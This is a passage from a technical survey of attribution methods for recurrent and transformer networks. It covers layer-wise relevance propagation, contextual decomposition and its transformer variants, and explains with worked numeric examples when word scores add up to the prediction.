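The expansion overstates the signal's relevance because it uses the slope of tanh at zero, where it is steepest, and so ignores saturation. In the two-word example, c is 1 and the signal's term is 0.881 × 1 = 0.881, although there is only 0.671 to pass on. At x1 = 5, the term is 4.40 and the prediction is 0.881. The argument therefore supports giving the signal all the available relevance, but it doesn't derive that amount. The term equals the available relevance only if the identity or ReLU replaces tanh.

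Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, are sceptical of the whole framework. They prove for ReLU networks that if the root points may change with a layer's input, a user can justify any scores. If the root points stay locally constant, the result is similar in form to gradient times input. The Taylor expansion is also valid only if the root point lies in the same linear region of the network as the input, and in a small test network many root points did not. Their proofs don't cover LSTMs, but the argument for the signal-takes-all rule has a comparable weakness, because it treats c as a constant even though c stands for everything above the product and depends on the same words.

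The argument also depends on the gate never reaching zero. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) deals with Mamba, a newer family of recurrent models whose gates use the function z × sigmoid(z). This function is zero at z = 0, so a root point can lie on either side of the product. The method divides the relevance equally between the gate and the signal, which worked better in the paper's tests than giving the gate nothing. But the signal-takes-all rule did best in the tests on standard LSTMs.

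### Forget gates and early words

Relevance that travels back through the memory passes a forget gate at every word. Suppose that word t writes the content p_t and the memory at the end has relevance R. If we ignore the route through h_(t-1), the content's share is

R × p_t × (product of all later forget gates) / c_T

Forget gates of 0.9 shrink content from 20 words earlier to 0.12 of its original size, and gates of 0.5 shrink it to about a millionth. Relevance is conserved, because the more recent words receive what the early words lose. The scores also reflect the memory accurately, since the forward pass shrank the early content by the same factor. An early word may still have mattered in another way, for instance by setting a gate.

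Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues respond by redesigning the LSTM. They fix the forget gate at 1, so nothing fades. They replace the tanh of the new content with a positive function, so the memory only grows and its terms can't cancel. The content depends only on the current word and the gates only on earlier outputs, which leaves no doubt about which route a word's influence takes. A second design also drops the output gate, which could otherwise hide a contribution until later. The third has no gates at all:

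```
z_t = a × sigmoid(W x_t + b)
c_t = c_(t-1) + z_t
h_t = a' × tanh(c_t)
```

Here a and a' are fixed scaling factors. The memory's relevance divides among the words in proportion to z_t. But the redesign makes the other leak worse. It gives the content a bias between −1 and −5 to stop the memory from drifting upwards, and under the epsilon rule a large negative bias inflates the words' scores. If W x_t is 5 and b is −3, the rule splits a content relevance of 1 into 2.5 for the word and −1.5 for the bias.

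A redesigned LSTM may need more memory cells than a standard one to solve the same problem. A developer has to choose the design before training, so it can't be used to explain a standard LSTM that is already in use.

### When LRP is just gradient times input

The epsilon rule with no stabiliser equals gradient times input if ReLU and max pooling are the only nonlinearities in the network. Ancona and colleagues show why. Let m_j be a unit's relevance divided by its value x_j. Substituting R_j = x_j × m_j into the epsilon rule and dividing by a_i gives

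m_i = sum over j of w_ij × (x_j / z_j) × m_j

This is the chain rule for derivatives, except that the activation function's slope is replaced by x_j / z_j, its output divided by its input. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. For tanh at an input of 1, the ratio is 0.762 and the slope is 0.420.

The ratio makes LRP resistant to saturation, because for tanh it equals the average slope between zero and z. When x1 rises to 5 in the two-word example, gradient times input gives the first word 0.001, but LRP with the signal-takes-all rule gives it the full 0.881. The equivalence does not hold for LSTMs because they contain tanh functions, sigmoid functions and products.

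In a ReLU network, LRP with the epsilon rule is equivalent to gradient times input, even with biases, so it conserves the prediction no better. The 2019 overview lists f(x) as the total for one method but not the other, a difference that holds only for networks with other nonlinearities, such as LSTMs.

### One custom backward pass

LRP takes the same 2T cell steps as the gradient, but with the signal-takes-all rule each backward step takes less computation. No relevance enters the three gates, so the backward pass uses only two of the eight weight matrices. For the 60-number LSTM, that is 7,200 multiplications per word instead of 28,800, plus some divisions.

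For networks that make a prediction after every word, another method conserves a total with even less computation. Each word's score is the change in the prediction when the network reads it. The scores add up to the final prediction minus the initial one, and computing them requires only the forward pass. In the two-word example, the memory goes from 0 to 0.762 to 0.671, so the scores are 0.762 and −0.091. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, prefer this method to LRP for dividing a game's final reward among the player's moves. One reason is that a move's LRP score can depend on what happened later, which can make the rewards vary a lot. That dependence is usually an advantage when explaining a finished sentence, because later words can change what an earlier word contributes.

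LRP also takes work to implement. Standard software computes derivatives automatically, but someone has to write a relevance rule for each type of layer. Ancona and colleagues needed only a few lines of code to replace the slope with the ratio for activation functions, but products require special treatment.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simplify the work by telling the software to treat parts of the forward pass as constants and then running ordinary gradient times input. In the two-word example, the program would compute

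f = x1 × [tanh(x1) / x1] × [sigmoid(x2)]

with the bracketed parts held constant. The derivative with respect to x1 is 0.671 and the derivative with respect to x2 is 0, so multiplying by the inputs gives the signal-takes-all scores. For the half-each rule, the program holds half of the product constant. The running time for Mamba was comparable to that of gradient times input. The scores came much closer to adding up to the prediction, and the researchers attribute the remaining gap to biases.

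Applying layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba first required finding the three components where ordinary derivatives break conservation, then writing a rule for each. In a test of how well the scores predicted the effect of removing words from film reviews, omitting the rule for the component that carries information along the sequence worsened the result from 1.978 to 0.577. Checking the sum of the scores can reveal a missing rule of this kind, but not a poor choice among the four product rules, because all of them satisfy conservation.

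## Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition (CD), introduced by Murdoch and colleagues, estimates what a word or phrase contributes alone and keeps the effect of combining it with other words separate. Gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients measure a word's effect within its sentence. For example, the phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative, although the word "favorite" is positive. When Murdoch and colleagues trained an LSTM on Yelp reviews, those three methods all scored "favorite" as negative or neutral, while CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

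### Two parts carried through the network

The user chooses one word or several consecutive words, called "the phrase" below. The program then runs the LSTM forwards and splits both of its vectors at every step:

```
h_t = β_t + γ_t
c_t = β^c_t + γ^c_t
```

The β part comes from the phrase alone, and the γ part contains everything else, including all joint effects of the phrase and the other words. Both parts start at zero. The phrase's score is the dot product of β_T, the β part after the last word, and the weight vector of the target class.

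Contextual decomposition needs special rules for activation functions and products, but not for weighted sums, since W(β + γ) = Wβ + Wγ. The input to each gate is therefore the sum of three terms, one each for the phrase, the rest of the sentence and the bias. The current word's contribution, U x_t, is added to the phrase term if the word is in the phrase and to the rest-of-sentence term otherwise.

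### Splitting tanh and the sigmoid

CD divides the output of an activation function by adding the input terms one at a time, recording how much each one changes the output, and averaging over all orders. This is the Shapley calculation applied to a single tanh or sigmoid. For two terms, y1 and y2, it gives

share of y1 = ½ × [tanh(y1) − tanh(0)] + ½ × [tanh(y1 + y2) − tanh(y2)]

Suppose that y1 = 1 and y2 = 2. The values needed are tanh(1) = 0.762, tanh(2) = 0.964 and tanh(3) = 0.995, so the shares are:

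- y1: ½ × 0.762 + ½ × (0.995 − 0.964) = 0.396
- y2: ½ × 0.964 + ½ × (0.995 − 0.762) = 0.599

They add up to 0.995, the output for the full input of 3. The calculation stays small because an activation function in an LSTM never has more than four input terms, which can be ordered in 24 ways.

The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so the changes add up to the output minus 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 belongs to none of the terms. Murdoch and colleagues report better results when the bias always comes first in the order. INK Lab @ USC's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), a collection of software for explaining text classifiers, includes CD code that carries Murdoch's copyright notice. In that code, the bias gets all of sigmoid(b), and the phrase and the rest divide what remains. In a gate without a bias, the bias share is therefore sigmoid(0) = 0.5. A word thus gets no credit for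 the half of the gate that would be open without it, whereas some LRP rules do give it that credit.

### Sorting the products

Each gate is now a sum of three shares, and so is the new content. Multiplying the input gate by the new content gives nine products, which CD assigns as follows:

| | Content from the phrase | Content from the rest | Content from the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate share of the phrase | β | γ | β |
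| Gate share of the rest | γ | γ | γ |
| Gate share of the bias | β | γ | γ |

Multiplying the forget gate by the old memory gives six more products. The two that multiply old memory in β by the gate's phrase or bias share stay in β, and the other four go to γ. In total, five of the fifteen products end up in β.

The paper always assigns the product of the two biases to γ, but the code assigns it to β when the current word belongs to the phrase.

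Finally, the program splits tanh(c_t) between β^c_t and γ^c_t with the two-term formula and multiplies both shares by the whole output gate. Murdoch and colleagues found that splitting the output gate too did not improve the results. Because the gate is not split, a word gets no credit for opening it. Words outside the phrase can also affect β through this gate, so β does not depend on the phrase alone.

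Contextual decomposition assigns every product to exactly one of β_t and γ_t, so their sum always equals h_t. The output layer's bias belongs to neither part. Saphra and Lopez (2020) checked the sum in a language model with 400 memory cells in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*. The average relative error in the raw scores was below 0.00001.

### The two-word example

Let the first word be the phrase. It writes 0.762 into the memory, all of which is β. The forget gate is 0.881, of which the bias share is 0.5 and the second word's share is 0.381. Multiplying the gate by the memory gives two products:

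- bias share: 0.5 × 0.762 = 0.381, which stays in β
- second word's share: 0.381 × 0.762 = 0.290, which moves to γ

If the phrase is the second word instead, the whole memory comes from the rest of the sentence, so β is zero. If the phrase is both words, it accounts for the whole memory, so γ is zero.

| Phrase | Score (β) | γ | β + γ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First word | 0.381 | 0.290 | 0.671 |
| Second word | 0 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
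| Both words | 0.671 | 0 | 0.671 |

Every row adds up to the prediction, but the two word scores add up to only 0.381. Subtracting them from the score for the two words together leaves the interaction, 0.671 − 0.381 − 0 = 0.290. Occlusion counts this interaction in full for each word, Shapley values divide it equally between them, and CD includes it in neither word's score.

At x2 = −4, where the prediction is 0.014, the first word still scores 0.381 and the second still scores 0, while the interaction is −0.367. It is reasonable to say that the first word raises the prediction and that combining it with the second cancels nearly all of the increase, but the first word's score can't be a share of the prediction because it is larger than the prediction itself.

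### Why the word scores have no fixed total

The missing interactions are one reason why CD's word scores need not add up to f(x). Another, which applies even to a network without gates, is that the program divides the tanh in a separate run for each word. Suppose the memory adds up three words, each of which contributes 1, and the prediction is tanh(1 + 1 + 1) = 0.995. Each run divides the tanh between one word's 1 and the other words' 2, which gives the word a score of 0.396, as calculated above. The three scores add up to 1.19, more than the prediction. With 20 such words, each would score 0.381 and the total would be 7.6, although the prediction can't exceed 1.

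The excess arises because each run averages over the orders of only two items, the chosen word and everything else. Shapley values average over the orders of all the words and would give each of the three words 0.332. The total of the CD scores can therefore be too low because of products or too high because of saturation. The two errors may partly cancel, as with gradient times input, but this is not guaranteed.

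The overview by Arras and colleagues lists f(x) as the sum of CD's scores over all the inputs. This is wrong because CD, like occlusion, has no fixed total. The β and γ of a single run do add up to f(x), apart from the output bias. The scores of all the inputs add up to f(x) in special cases, such as an additive network. In Arras and colleagues' tests, the total of the two numbers' CD scores matched the prediction for addition but not for subtraction.

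The code supports this reading. A comment describes a sanity check in which the phrase's score plus the score of the rest should equal the LSTM's output minus the output bias. The CD function has no such check for the sum of individual words' scores. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019), which builds on CD, describes its measures of importance as "non-additive".

Saphra and Lopez even turned the mismatch into a measurement. For two words A and B, they calculate

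‖β_AB − (β_A + β_B)‖ / ‖β_AB‖

where β_AB is the β vector when both words form the chosen set. The result is zero if the separate parts add up to the joint part. In the two-word example it is 0.290 / 0.671 = 0.43. In their language model, the value was higher on average for words close together in a sentence. Among words the same distance apart, it was generally higher for those with a closer grammatical link. These gaps reflect how the network combines words, so rescaling the scores to fit the prediction would hide the information that CD was designed to extract.

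### One pass for every word or phrase

A decomposed LSTM step multiplies β and γ by the weight matrices separately for the input gate, the forget gate and the new content. This takes eleven multiplications instead of eight, or 38% more. The step also evaluates each activation function at several points instead of one.

Scoring every word takes T of these passes. There are T(T+1)/2 phrases of consecutive words if single words count as phrases, and each needs its own pass:

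| Words in the text | Passes to score all words | Passes to score all phrases |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 20 | 210 |
| 40 | 40 | 820 |
| 160 | 160 | 12,880 |

A program can save much of this work by first storing the results of one plain pass. β is zero until the phrase begins, so each run can start at the phrase's first word. For single words, this saves nearly half the steps, as it does for occlusion. Because γ is h minus β, the program only has to multiply β by three matrices at each step. A decomposed step can then take less computation than a plain one, but the total still grows with the square of the text's length.

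CD can take less computation than LRP and the gradient methods when there are many classes, an advantage the 2019 overview leaves out. Its split of h_T doesn't depend on the target class, so multiplying β_T by the output weights scores the phrase for every class at once. LRP and the gradient methods need another backward pass for each additional class. With five classes and 20 words, LRP still takes fewer passes, six compared with 20 for CD. But a language model has a class for every word it can predict, often tens of thousands, so scoring the input words for all of those classes takes far fewer passes with CD.

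### What phrase and interaction scores show

Murdoch and colleagues tested phrase scores on reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film reviews in which people have labelled the sentiment of each phrase. They looked for phrases that made up between one and two thirds of a review and had the opposite sentiment to the whole. One review says that it is "easy to love" an actress but harder to understand her choices. A method that scores phrases by their own sentiment should separate the positive phrases from the negative ones. They measured the separation with a statistic that is 0 for no difference in the expected direction and 1 for complete separation:

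| Method | Separation of positive and negative phrases |
|---|---:|
| CD | 0.74 |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 |

Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score.

The test suits CD because people labelled each phrase by its meaning in isolation, which CD is also designed to score. Arras and colleagues object that these labels don't account for the rest of the sentence. If a network uses "favorite" as part of the negative phrase "used to be my favorite", a negative score for "favorite" may correctly describe its role. The gradient method was also at a disadvantage because Murdoch and colleagues differentiated the probability, which saturates, instead of the raw score.

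They also compared word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression. On SST, the correlation was 0.76 for CD, 0.72 for integrated gradients and 0.51 for occlusion. On Yelp reviews, CD reached 0.52, while cell decomposition, an earlier method that divides the LSTM's output among the words, reached 0.56. Arras and colleagues consider this comparison inadequate too, because logistic regression ignores word order, which an LSTM can use.

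CD's interaction scores are more distinctive. To measure the effect of combining a negation with the words it negates, as in "isn't very interesting", Murdoch and colleagues subtracted the separate scores of the two parts from the score of the whole phrase. CD's scores clearly separated phrases that negation makes negative from phrases that it makes positive, such as "isn't a bad film", and were among the most extreme of all the interactions measured. Occlusion can also produce interaction scores, but its scores for the two kinds of negation overlapped noticeably around zero.

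Because β_T is a vector, CD also lets researchers compare phrases. The phrase vectors closest to "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", and those closest to "not entertaining" included "not funny".

### Assigning the interactions to the phrase

CD puts every product of a phrase and another word into γ. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) argues that this discards relevant information. In "The boys near the car greet", the subject "boys" determines the form of the verb, but the words in between determine when the network needs that information. The paper's *generalised contextual decomposition* lets the user choose which products count towards the phrase.

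Their main setting assigns content from the phrase to the phrase even when another word opens the gate, as in the LRP rule that gives all relevance to the signal. It still assigns the product to γ when the phrase opens the gate for another word's content. The product of two biases goes to the phrase when the current word belongs to it, as in the code described above.

In the two-word example, the interaction of 0.290 now goes to the first word, so the scores are 0.671 and 0, which match those from that LRP rule and add up to the prediction. But the three-word tanh example would still give 1.19, because the new rule changes how CD sorts products, not how it splits a tanh.

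Jumelet and colleagues also object to putting the bias first in every order, because the bias then gets the same share however large the other terms are. If a tanh receives 1 from the phrase and 1 from the bias, the output is 0.964. Putting the bias first gives 0.762 to the bias and 0.202 to the phrase, although the two terms are equal. Averaging over both orders gives each 0.482. Jumelet and colleagues discovered the effect of this choice only after their paper had been reviewed. Using all orders changed their numbers but not their main conclusions.

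Jumelet and colleagues applied the method to an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, and expressed each contribution as a fraction of the raw score for a verb or pronoun. Plural verbs depended strongly on the subject, but singular verbs did not. Masculine and feminine pronouns showed a similar asymmetry. They conclude that singular and masculine are the model's defaults, stored in its weights, and that information from the words matters mainly for plural and feminine forms. To reach this conclusion, they had to measure the contributions of the biases and the starting state. A method that attributes the whole prediction to the words would obscure these contributions.

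### Image networks and hierarchies

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended CD to convolutional networks, which process images. They first kept the averaging over orders, but it worked poorly on deep networks, so they changed two rules.

One rule divides a layer's bias between β and γ in proportion to the absolute values of their terms. If the phrase (here a patch of the image) contributes 3, the rest contributes −1 and the bias is 2, the phrase gets 1.5 of the bias and the rest gets 0.5. This makes β 4.5 and γ −0.5, which add up to the layer's value of 4.

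The other rule concerns ReLU. It calculates the phrase's part as if nothing else were present:

```
new β = ReLU(β)
new γ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)
```

The two parts still add up to the true output, but under this rule the scores of separate inputs may not, even when there are only two inputs. Suppose that one input contributes 3 to a ReLU and the other −2, so the output is 1. Averaging over orders gives scores of 2 and −1, which add up to 1. The new rule gives ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0, which add up to 3. Singh and colleagues' rule improved the explanations of deep image networks but made conservation across separate inputs less likely.

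Their main addition is a way to choose phrases worth showing, called agglomerative contextual decomposition. For text, the procedure is:

1. Score every word separately.
2. Select the groups whose scores are close to the highest.
3. Extend each selected group by one neighbouring word, and rank each extension by how much it changes the group's score.
4. Repeat until all the words form one group.

The result is a tree, which for "not very good" shows that "very" strengthens "good" and that "not" then makes the phrase negative. The top of the tree contains all the words, so its score is the network's prediction, but the scores at the bottom need not add up to it.

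An LSTM wrongly classified one review as positive. The tree correctly showed "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase, about the cast failing to lift the film out of the ordinary, as negative. The error appeared only when the two phrases were joined, so a list of word scores could not have located it.

Singh and colleagues also asked eleven graduate students to identify the more accurate of two models from explanations of their predictions. For film reviews, the students did better than chance with the trees and with plain CD, but not with integrated gradients or occlusion. Results with the trees and plain CD did not differ statistically significantly, so for text the study gives little reason to prefer the trees.

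### Contextual decomposition for transformers

Attention is hard to decompose in a transformer because the queries, keys and values can all depend on the phrase. Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues introduced a version called CD-T that avoids this difficulty by splitting only the values (*Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, 2024). The phrase's part of the attention output is Pβ_V, where β_V is its part of the values and P is the whole matrix of attention weights. They say this was easier to implement and gave reliable results.

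They later replaced this rule. In Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, the queries and keys are split as well:

```
β_scores = β_Q β_K^T / √d
β_P      = softmax(β_scores)
β_out    = β_P β_V
γ_out    = P V − β_out
```

Here d is the length of a key vector. The phrase's part is the output of attention applied only to the phrase's queries, keys and values.

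The two-word example has an exact counterpart in attention. Suppose the second token's query gives attention scores of 2 for the first token and 0 for itself. Softmax converts these to 0.881 and 0.119. If the values are 0.762 and 0, the output is 0.881 × 0.762 = 0.671. The original CD-T rule assigns all 0.671 to the first token. Under the later rule, the first token contributes nothing to the query, so both β_scores are zero and softmax gives each token 0.5. The first token then scores 0.5 × 0.762 = 0.381, the second scores 0, and the remaining 0.290 is again an interaction.

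This default depends on the length of the text because of the softmax. With 1,000 tokens, softmax turns 1,000 zeros into proportions of 0.001. A single token would then get credit for only a thousandth of the value it passes to another token through attention, and nearly all the rest would count as interaction. Under the later rule, a single token's score could therefore be very small even if the model attends strongly to it.

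In the earlier paper, Hsu and colleagues tested word and phrase scores on BERT classifiers for film reviews and news topics. Eleven graduate students ranked explanations by how much each increased their trust in the model. CD-T had an average rank of 2.1 out of 4, about the same as integrated gradients and better than LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. When the students had to pick the more accurate of two news classifiers, integrated gradients helped them more than CD-T did. Greater trust is also weak evidence that an explanation is accurate, because people can trust a plausible explanation that misdescribes the network.

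The later paper applies CD-T to *circuits*, small sets of internal components that account for how a model performs a task. The components are attention heads, the separate attention calculations within a layer. For each head, β starts as the difference between the head's output on the current input and its average output on comparison texts, and γ starts as that average. Carrying both parts forward shows how the head affects the prediction or other heads. According to Hsu and colleagues, one decomposition takes about as much computation as a forward pass, or less if the program reuses stored values, and less than three times as much memory as a forward pass. The total computation is proportional to the number of heads and the number of input examples. Treating a head as a separate component at each position in the text multiplies the number of decompositions.

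The benchmark for CD-T was a set of circuits that researchers had found by hand for three tasks, such as completing "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". CD-T took seconds, while ACDC, an established automated method, often took hours. CD-T's average score for recovering the known circuits was 97%. Random ranking would score 50%, and 100% means that every head in the known circuit ranks above every other head. CD-T also matched the full model's performance with fewer heads than EAP, a faster gradient-based method. However, the hand-found circuits performed better than CD-T's circuits of the same size. The models were GPT-2 small and a four-layer transformer, both tiny by current standards.

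CD-T also requires someone to supply comparison texts that change the relevant detail, such as a name or a year. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) modifies CD-T to work without these texts, so that it can help adapt models to languages with little training data.

For these circuits, CD-T is used to rank heads rather than to divide the prediction. When the target is another head, the score is the total absolute size of β divided by that of γ. This ratio has no sign, so a head that works against the correct answer can rank as high as one that supports it. Hsu and colleagues found this useful for detecting heads with negative effects. But the scores are not amounts of the prediction, so their sum has no meaning, even though β + γ is exact in every run.

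## Gradient and relevance methods in transformers

A transformer holds one vector of numbers for each token and updates all the vectors in every layer. Attention gives each token a weighted average of the tokens' values, with weights that a softmax computes from queries and keys. A feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Through *residual connections*, the layer adds each block's output to the vector that went in. *LayerNorm* keeps the numbers in a steady range. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation:

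y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(Var + ε)

Var is the variance of the entries, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Learned weights and biases then rescale and shift the result. A common variant, RMSNorm, does not subtract the mean.

Gradient times input takes one forward and one backward pass in a transformer, but the sum of its scores can be far from the prediction. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traces this error to LayerNorm and attention and derives a formula for the error from each.

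### LayerNorm cancels the total

The argument behind Euler's condition gives the first formula quickly. If every entry of the vector grows by a factor k, the deviations from the mean also grow by k, and the variance grows by k²:

y_i(kx) = k × (x_i − mean) / √(k² × Var + ε)

The derivative with respect to k, taken at k = 1, is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores for the output y_i. It equals

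y_i × (1 − Var / (Var + ε))

The factor in brackets is the same for every output, so it applies to the whole layer:

sum of scores below LayerNorm = (1 − Var / (Var + ε)) × sum of scores above it

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, the factor is about 0.00001, so almost none of the total is left. Doubling LayerNorm's input vector doubles both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation they are divided by, so the output hardly changes. The sum of the scores measures how the output responds to this kind of proportional scaling, so it is close to zero.

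Individual scores can be sizable even when they add up to zero. LayerNorm turns the vector (5, 3, 1) into (1.22, 0, −1.22). If the prediction is the first of these outputs, gradient times input gives the three input entries scores of 0.51, −0.61 and 0.10. These scores add up to zero, although the prediction is 1.22.

Residual connections can carry relevance around a LayerNorm inside a layer, but GPT-2 and Llama normalise once more just before the output layer, and no residual connection bypasses that step. The scores of the last hidden vector therefore sum to almost zero in these models, however large the prediction is.

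### Attention adds a covariance

For each position in the text, an attention head computes an average y = p_1·x_1 + ... + p_T·x_T. (The matrix that turns token vectors into values can count as a separate linear layer.) The weights p come from applying softmax to the attention scores q_1, ..., q_T, each of which is the product of a query and a key. If all the token vectors grow by a factor k, each q grows by k², because the query and the key both grow. The derivative of the output at k = 1 is then

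y + 2 × Cov(q, x)

For an attention layer with output y, gradient times input passes down the relevance of y plus an extra term, which is 2 Cov(q, x) multiplied by the derivative of the model output f with respect to y. Cov(q, x) is the covariance between the attention scores q and the token vectors x, with the attention weights as probabilities. It is counted twice because it arises once through the queries and once through the keys.

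Ali and colleagues state the result for inputs with a mean of zero, but it holds without that assumption because the two extra terms in their general formula are already covariances. It does require queries and keys without biases.

The attention version of the two-word example has attention scores of 2 and 0, weights of 0.881 and 0.119, values of 0.762 and 0, and an output of 0.671. The covariance is 0.160, so the attribution scores add up to 0.671 + 2 × 0.160 = 0.991, almost 50% more than the prediction. If the two values are swapped, the head attends mainly to the token whose value is zero. The output is then 0.091 and the covariance is −0.160, so the total is −0.229, which has the wrong sign.

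### Treating the weights and the divisor as constants

Ali and colleagues correct both errors by treating the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor as constants and then computing gradient times input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later used the same shortcut for Mamba.

This procedure is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. With constant weights, each output y_j is a weighted sum of the inputs, so gradient times input gives token i the score

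R(x_i) = x_i × (sum over j of p_ij × ∂f/∂y_j)

The relevance of an output is R_j = y_j × ∂f/∂y_j. Replacing ∂f/∂y_j with R_j / y_j gives

R(x_i) = sum over j of (x_i × p_ij / y_j) × R_j

This is the epsilon rule without a stabiliser, with attention weights in place of the learned weights. For each output the fractions add up to 1, so the head passes on exactly the relevance it received. LayerNorm works the same way, because once the divisor is constant, only the subtraction of the mean remains, which is linear. In the example above, the entries 5, 3 and 1 now get 2.04, −0.61 and −0.20, which add up to 1.22.

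In their 2025 paper on transformers, Arras and colleagues prove the equivalence for each type of layer. They also note that the gradient version never divides by y_j, so it needs no stabiliser and loses no relevance to one.

Holding the attention weights constant assigns no relevance to the queries and keys. In the two-token example, the first token gets the whole 0.671, as with the LSTM rule that gives everything to the signal. The second token scores zero, even though its query directed 88% of the attention to the first token. A word whose only role is to direct attention to other words therefore gets no relevance.

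The biases of the linear layers and the bias LayerNorm adds at the end still absorb some of the total. Llama models have no biases in these places, so they avoid this loss. For other models, Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero to check that the software conserves the total.

Activation functions can also break conservation, because Ali and colleagues used ordinary derivatives for them. GELU, a common choice in transformers, multiplies its input z by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z. At z = 1 the output is 0.841, but the derivative times the input is 1.083. Later versions of the method also hold this multiplier constant, which makes the derivative times the input equal the output of 0.841.

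*Revisiting LRP* identifies a further loss of relevance in the *positional encoding*, which represents each token's position in the text. Some models add a position vector to each token's embedding. The epsilon rule divides the relevance between the two, so a program that counts only the embedding's share misses the rest. Ali and colleagues scored the sum of the embedding and position vector, so their totals include both shares.

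### Totals and running times in 2022

Ali and colleagues tested conservation on two small models, a classifier of film reviews and a graph transformer that recognised handwritten digits. For each example, they plotted the sum of the scores against the model's output. With the corrected method, the points lay close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. Ali and colleagues attribute the small remaining gaps to biases. With plain gradient times input, the points were far from the diagonal, and for the digits the sum tended to fall as the output rose.

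They also measured the average time per film review:

| Calculation | Seconds |
|---|---:|
| Prediction | 0.024 |
| Gradient times input | 0.017 |
| The same with constant attention weights | 0.014 |
| The same with constant attention weights and LayerNorm divisor | 0.012 |

The last three figures presumably leave out the forward pass, since no explanation can be faster than the forward pass it depends on. The corrected version is the fastest because its backward pass requires less computation. Attention normally requires four large matrix products in the backward pass, but when the attention weights are held constant, only the product for the values remains. These results are from 2022 and cover short sentences and a small model. The saving could be larger on long inputs, where attention takes up most of the computation.

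### AttnLRP: relevance for queries and keys

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) propagates relevance to the queries and keys, which requires one rule for the product of attention weights and values and another for the softmax.

The rule for products gives each of two factors half the relevance, as one of the LSTM rules does, and each of N factors 1/N. Achtibat and colleagues derive it from Shapley values with a baseline of zero, which divide a product equally among its factors. In attention, the epsilon rule first divides an output's relevance among the terms p_i × v_i, where p_i is a token's attention weight and v_i is its value. The product rule then splits each term's share equally between the weight and the value. It also applies to the products of queries and keys.

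For the softmax, let R_i be the relevance of the weight p_i. The attention score q_i gets

q_i × (R_i − p_i × sum of all R's)

This is gradient times input applied to the softmax alone, and it does not preserve the total. Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss by noting that a softmax over T zeros returns 1/T for each token, so part of its output, like a bias, does not come from the input. They assign the missing relevance to this hidden bias and regard it as preserved because the original version of LRP counts biases as additional neurons, but it is still missing from the sum of the word scores.

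In the two-token example, half of the 0.671 goes to the first token's value and half to its attention weight. The softmax passes on only 0.080 of the second half, and the hidden bias absorbs the other 0.255. The query and the key then share the 0.080 equally:

| | Value | Key | Query | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First token | 0.335 | 0.040 | – | 0.375 |
| Second token | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

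The word scores add up to 0.415, or 62% of the prediction, but the second token gets some credit for directing attention to the first.

The softmax rule can also capture a harmful effect, which none of the four LSTM product rules could do. If the two values are swapped, so that the head attends mainly to a token that contributes nothing, the softmax passes on −0.080. The first token gets −0.040 because it draws attention away from the second. This negative score is sensible, but the total is now −0.035, while the prediction is 0.091.

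The softmax also saturates. If the first attention score were 10 instead of 2, the first token would receive almost all of the attention, and the softmax would pass on less than a thousandth of the relevance it receives. Queries and keys therefore get the least credit when they concentrate attention most strongly on one token. Achtibat and colleagues note that relevance can still reach the words through the values, but a head that attends almost entirely to one token loses about half of its relevance.

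The softmax rule also divides relevance between tokens somewhat arbitrarily. Adding the same number to every attention score changes neither the attention weights nor the total relevance that the softmax passes on, but it changes how that total is divided between the tokens. For example, attention scores of 2 and 0 receive 0.080 and 0, while scores of 1 and −1 receive 0.040 each.

A rule can force the softmax to conserve relevance, but this can make the scores useless. The softmax turns even an attention score of zero into a positive weight, which can have relevance. If a rule passes that relevance back to the attention score, the next step has to divide it among terms that add up to zero, and the result diverges. Earlier versions of LRP risked this by either spreading the share of the softmax's hidden bias equally over the inputs or passing each output's relevance straight to the matching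 input. Achtibat and colleagues tried both on Llama 2 with a question about Mount Everest. The scores ranged from about −10^15 to 10^15, compared with −4 to 4 under their own rule. A third option, leaving the hidden bias out of the denominator, can reverse the signs of the scores.

Achtibat and colleagues accept a loss of relevance only at the softmax. Their rules for products, activation functions and normalisation conserve total relevance, except for what ordinary biases and the stabiliser absorb. Like Ali and colleagues, they treat the LayerNorm divisor as a constant, because otherwise a bias would absorb more than 99% of the relevance.

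### LibraGrad: which layers break the total

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) gives a more general account of these errors, developed for image transformers. It uses Srinivas and Fleuret's standard, which requires the terms for the inputs and the biases together to add up to the output. It calls a function that meets this standard *FullGrad-complete*.

Linear layers, convolutions, average pooling and ReLU are complete. Any chain or sum of complete functions is also complete, so residual connections preserve completeness. Older image networks are built from these components, and Mehri and colleagues suggest this is why gradient methods worked well on them. Transformers add attention, normalisation, activation functions such as GELU, and products of two branches, none of which are complete.

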